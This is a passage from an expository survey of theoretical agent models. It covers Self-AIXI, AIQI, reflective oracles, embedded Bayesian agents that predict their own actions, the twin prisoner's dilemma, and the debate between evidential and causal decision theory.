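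A player who maximizes his worst-case payoff chooses the safe option, so he never learns whether experimenting would have been better. Minimizing the largest expected regret instead means experimenting with probability 15/16, which lowers that regret to 0.375. This rule can thus require randomization, as many equilibria do.

The proposal has no convergence theorem. Its proponents hope to prove that the agent learns to do well when the truth satisfies one of its incomplete hypotheses, and to derive results about games from this. The agent must choose its whole strategy in advance, because minimizing regret again after each observation could lead it to abandon its original plan.

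## Agents that predict their own actions

The players discussed so far know their own strategies and have to predict everything else. An agent may also have to predict itself, either because it lacks the resources to plan all its future actions or because it is part of the world it predicts. Its own strategy must then be among its hypotheses, so the grain of truth problem arises even when there are no other agents.

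### Self-prediction instead of planning

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard model of an agent that plans, is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal mixture over environments. At each step, it finds the best plan for the whole future and takes the first action in that plan. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out that this requires searching all possible sequences of actions. With only two actions available at each step, there are more than a billion sequences of length 30.

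Practical learning systems often reduce this computation by training a model to imitate the results of earlier searches, then using the model to guide later ones. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people do something similar. We make plans but don't know which strategy we will end up following.

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces planning with self-prediction. It has a mixture ξ over environments, which predicts observations, and a mixture ζ over strategies, which predicts the agent's own actions. After a history h, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

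Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now and ζ chooses all its later actions,

where ξ supplies the observations.

The agent thus improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. Because ζ learns from the agent's actual actions, it comes to predict these improvements too. Meulemans and colleagues explain that choosing the best action when ζ already predicts a one-step improvement amounts to planning two steps ahead, and that the effective planning horizon keeps growing as this process repeats. Catt and colleagues showed that, under additional assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's.

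### A class that contains the agent's own strategy

One of those assumptions is that the agent's own strategy belongs to the class over which ζ is a mixture. Without it, ζ isn't guaranteed to learn to predict the agent. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class with this property. Adding the agent's strategy to the class may change that strategy, as it may when two players try to predict each other.

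Wyeth and colleagues close this gap with a reflective oracle. They use the class of strategies that programs can carry out using the oracle, and let ζ be the dominating mixture in that class. A program with the oracle can find the action with the highest Q the same way it finds a best response in a game, so Self-AIXI's strategy is also in the class.

The first version of this theorem requires an environment mixture ξ whose predictions an ordinary program can compute. This restricts ξ, because no program can list all the environments with computable predictions. In the second version, environments may also use the oracle, so ξ can cover every environment that a program with the oracle can generate.

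### An agent that misjudges itself

Even with a grain of truth, Self-AIXI can behave badly forever, because ζ learns the agent's behavior only in situations the agent reaches. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between taking 3 units and opening a door. Behind the door, it can choose 10 units or nothing. It knows these payoffs and cares only about the current episode. A planning agent would open the door and take the 10.

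Self-AIXI first predicts what it would do behind the door. Let ζ contain two strategies that both take the 3 as long as the door has never been open. The first has weight 0.2, chooses the 10 behind the door, and opens the door in every later episode. The second has weight 0.8 and chooses nothing behind the door. The agent therefore estimates the value of opening the door as only 0.2 · 10 = 2 and takes the 3.

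Behind the door, the agent would in fact choose the 10. The first strategy is therefore its own, so ζ has a grain of truth. But the two strategies differ only behind the door, so their weights never change and the agent takes the 3 forever.

Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the agent to be "reasonable off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the best achievable value minus the value it expects from its own predicted behaviour. The expected shortfall after any other action must be at most some finite multiple of the expected shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. In the example, the shortfall is 8 behind the door and 0 after taking the 3, so no multiple satisfies the condition.

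Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of strategies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues use a version of it for their own agents and report that Solomonoff mixtures violate it.

Random exploration makes the condition unnecessary. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) modifies Self-AIXI to pick a random action with a small probability τ. If τ is 0.01 in the example, the agent opens the door by accident about once in 200 episodes, and then almost certainly chooses the 10. If both strategies in ζ allow for random moves, this one choice raises the weight of the correct strategy from 0.2 to 0.98, and the agent opens the door deliberately from then on.

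If there are A actions, an exploring agent follows any given sequence of m actions with probability at least (τ/A)ᵐ. So if its beliefs about its actual behaviour are accurate, its beliefs about every alternative of limited length are accurate too. Kim and Lee prove that if the agent has a grain of truth, its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable from its current position. Since the agent never stops exploring, ε can't be smaller than the value it loses through random moves.

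Kim and Lee also remove the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action, given its own future behaviour. For a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001. AIQI still needs a grain of truth, because its future rewards depend on a strategy that itself depends on its predictions. A reflective oracle again provides a suitable class.

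### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI learns about its strategy only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations. This separation is questionable if the environment contains agents that resemble Self-AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties for an agent that is part of its environment and has to reason about itself using models that fit inside the world they describe.

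The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues have hypotheses about whole universes. Each universe assigns a probability to each of the agent's next actions and to each observation that may follow. The agent's mixture ρ averages these probabilities, and the agent updates its weights on both its actions and its observations. To evaluate an action a, the agent updates on a and then predicts what will follow.

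This calculation would divide by zero if ρ gave a possible action zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

Let μ be the real environment and π the agent's actual strategy. Together they form the ground-truth universe, μ^π. The grain of truth condition is that ρ dominates μ^π.

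Meulemans and colleagues apply Blackwell and Dubins's result to show that ρ then merges strongly with μ^π (Theorem 3.11), so the agent learns to predict both its own actions and its observations.

The grain of truth condition is harder to meet for an embedded agent than for an observer of coin flips. A coin's bias doesn't depend on what the observer believes, but an embedded agent calculates its strategy from its prior, so changing the prior weights can change the strategy and with it the true universe. We therefore can't fix the true universe first and then choose a prior that includes it.

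An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over sequences of actions and observations doesn't satisfy the condition, because the behaviour of an agent that plans with this mixture lies outside the mixture's class, as Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter showed in 2025. Meulemans and colleagues offer two constructions that satisfy it. The first takes the class of environments computed by programs with access to a reflective oracle and extends it to universes. The second uses a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can query. They prove that such a predictor exists. The resulting class includes all computable universes, with more weight on those with shorter programs.

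Under such a prior, an agent's own strategy gives information about its surroundings. Suppose describing an agent takes 100 bits. A universe with two copies of it needs this description only once, so its weight is about 2^(−100), compared with 2^(−200) if the prior treated the two agents as unrelated. The limit on total excess log loss is then about 100 bits instead of 200. This is only an upper limit, and in some of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, linking the agents makes no difference to the predictions. But similar agents are common, for instance when developers build several AI systems from the same base model or organisms share genes.

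### The prisoner's dilemma between identical agents

The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, shows how this link changes behaviour. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But two copies that reason identically will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each.

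In a longer example, the agents have to discover that they are copies. They play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other using the same strategy. With the remaining probability, it treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from a common prior over deterministic strategies.

Let c be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy. If it is, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If it isn't, the agent's choice reveals nothing about the other's, and cooperating costs 1. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore

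c · 1 − (1 − c) · 1 = 2c − 1,

so the agent cooperates when c is above 1/2.

Every round in which the two act alike raises c. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and 5% of the prior over strategies is on permanent defection. Half of the remaining weight is on strategies that first cooperate against a defector in round 1, a quarter is on those that first do so in round 2, and so on.

| Rounds so far | What both did in the last round | Probability of a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
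|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | defected | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 2 | defected | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 3 | defected | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| 4 | defected | 0.504 | +0.01 |
| 5 | cooperated | 0.79 | +0.58 |

The agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. The class contains this strategy, so both agents have a grain of truth. If α were below about 0.048, permanent defection would remain too plausible an explanation for their matching actions, and they would never cooperate.

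If the opponent were a permanent defector and not a copy, this policy would earn the agent 0 instead of 1 in round 5. The agent would then know the opponent isn't a copy and would defect from then on.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

To describe where such agents end up, Meulemans and colleagues define an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. It consists of a strategy and a mixture over universes for each agent, with two conditions:

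- Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own mixture, with its predictions conditioned on each action it considers.
- Each mixture's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε for every event.

In repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see all actions, embedded Bayes-optimal agents provably reach an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if each has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. For every ε > 0, there is a round after which the agents' continued play forms such an equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε.

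In an ε-Nash equilibrium, ε limits how much a player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the new definition, ε limits the error in the agents' beliefs, and an agent may expect the others to act differently if it acts differently itself. Cooperation between the twins therefore fits the new definition, but it isn't an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1, because a player who defected alone would gain 1. If the agents' priors treat their own strategies and the others' as independent, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

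The new equilibrium depends heavily on beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − δ and puts almost all of δ on mutual defection. If it defects, it expects the other agent to defect too, so defecting is worth about 1. If it instead puts that probability on defecting alone, defecting is worth about 3. Both sets of beliefs approach the truth as δ shrinks, but only the first supports cooperation.

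Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all agents judge deviations using the same distribution over the ways their strategies might be related. Agents with identical mixtures approach an embedded equilibrium in repeated games. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded.

If the agents also have to learn the rewards, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs, much as a dogmatic prior can justify almost any behaviour. In this setting, even an ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate with its twin by coming to believe that its environment copies its actions. This belief is false but always consistent with the twin's behaviour.

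### Should a choice count as evidence?

The embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. A causal version of the agent would not treat the action it is considering as evidence about the universe, and it would defect against its twin.

Causal theorists argue that the twins choose separately, so neither can influence the other, and defecting adds 1 to an agent's payoff whatever its twin does. David Lewis defended this conclusion in 1979. In a standard objection to the evidential view, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be bad news about a person's genes, but quitting would not change them. On the causal view, an agent that cooperates to get good news about its twin makes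 the same mistake as a person who quits smoking to get good news about their genes.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that the twins' choices match because both come from the same decision procedure, so an agent that treats its choice as independent ignores a fact about its situation. Evidential twins also earn 2 each, while causal twins earn 1 each. Meulemans and colleagues cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed's thought experiments, in which causal decision theory leads to inconsistent choices over time. They add that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. This last point is a reason to study evidential agents, but it doesn't show that they choose correctly.

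The distinction can depend on a small detail in an agent's definition. Wyeth and colleagues found that one formula in the original Self-AIXI paper leaves out the update on the agent's latest action, which would make Self-AIXI a causal decision theorist for one step. They think the omission is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

Theorem 3.11 applies to any strategy that the mixture dominates, so it can't settle the dispute between evidential and causal agents. Both can learn to predict their actual play perfectly and still disagree about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

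Random exploration would provide evidence that favours defection. Suppose each twin normally cooperates but makes a random move with probability 0.01, independently of the other. When one twin defects by accident, the other still cooperates 99.5% of the time. An embedded agent with a grain of truth would learn this, conclude that defecting is worth about 2.99 and cooperating about 1.99, and start to defect on purpose. The exploration that corrects Self-AIXI's false beliefs about itself would therefore end the twins' cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues leave to future research how agents with such linked beliefs should explore.
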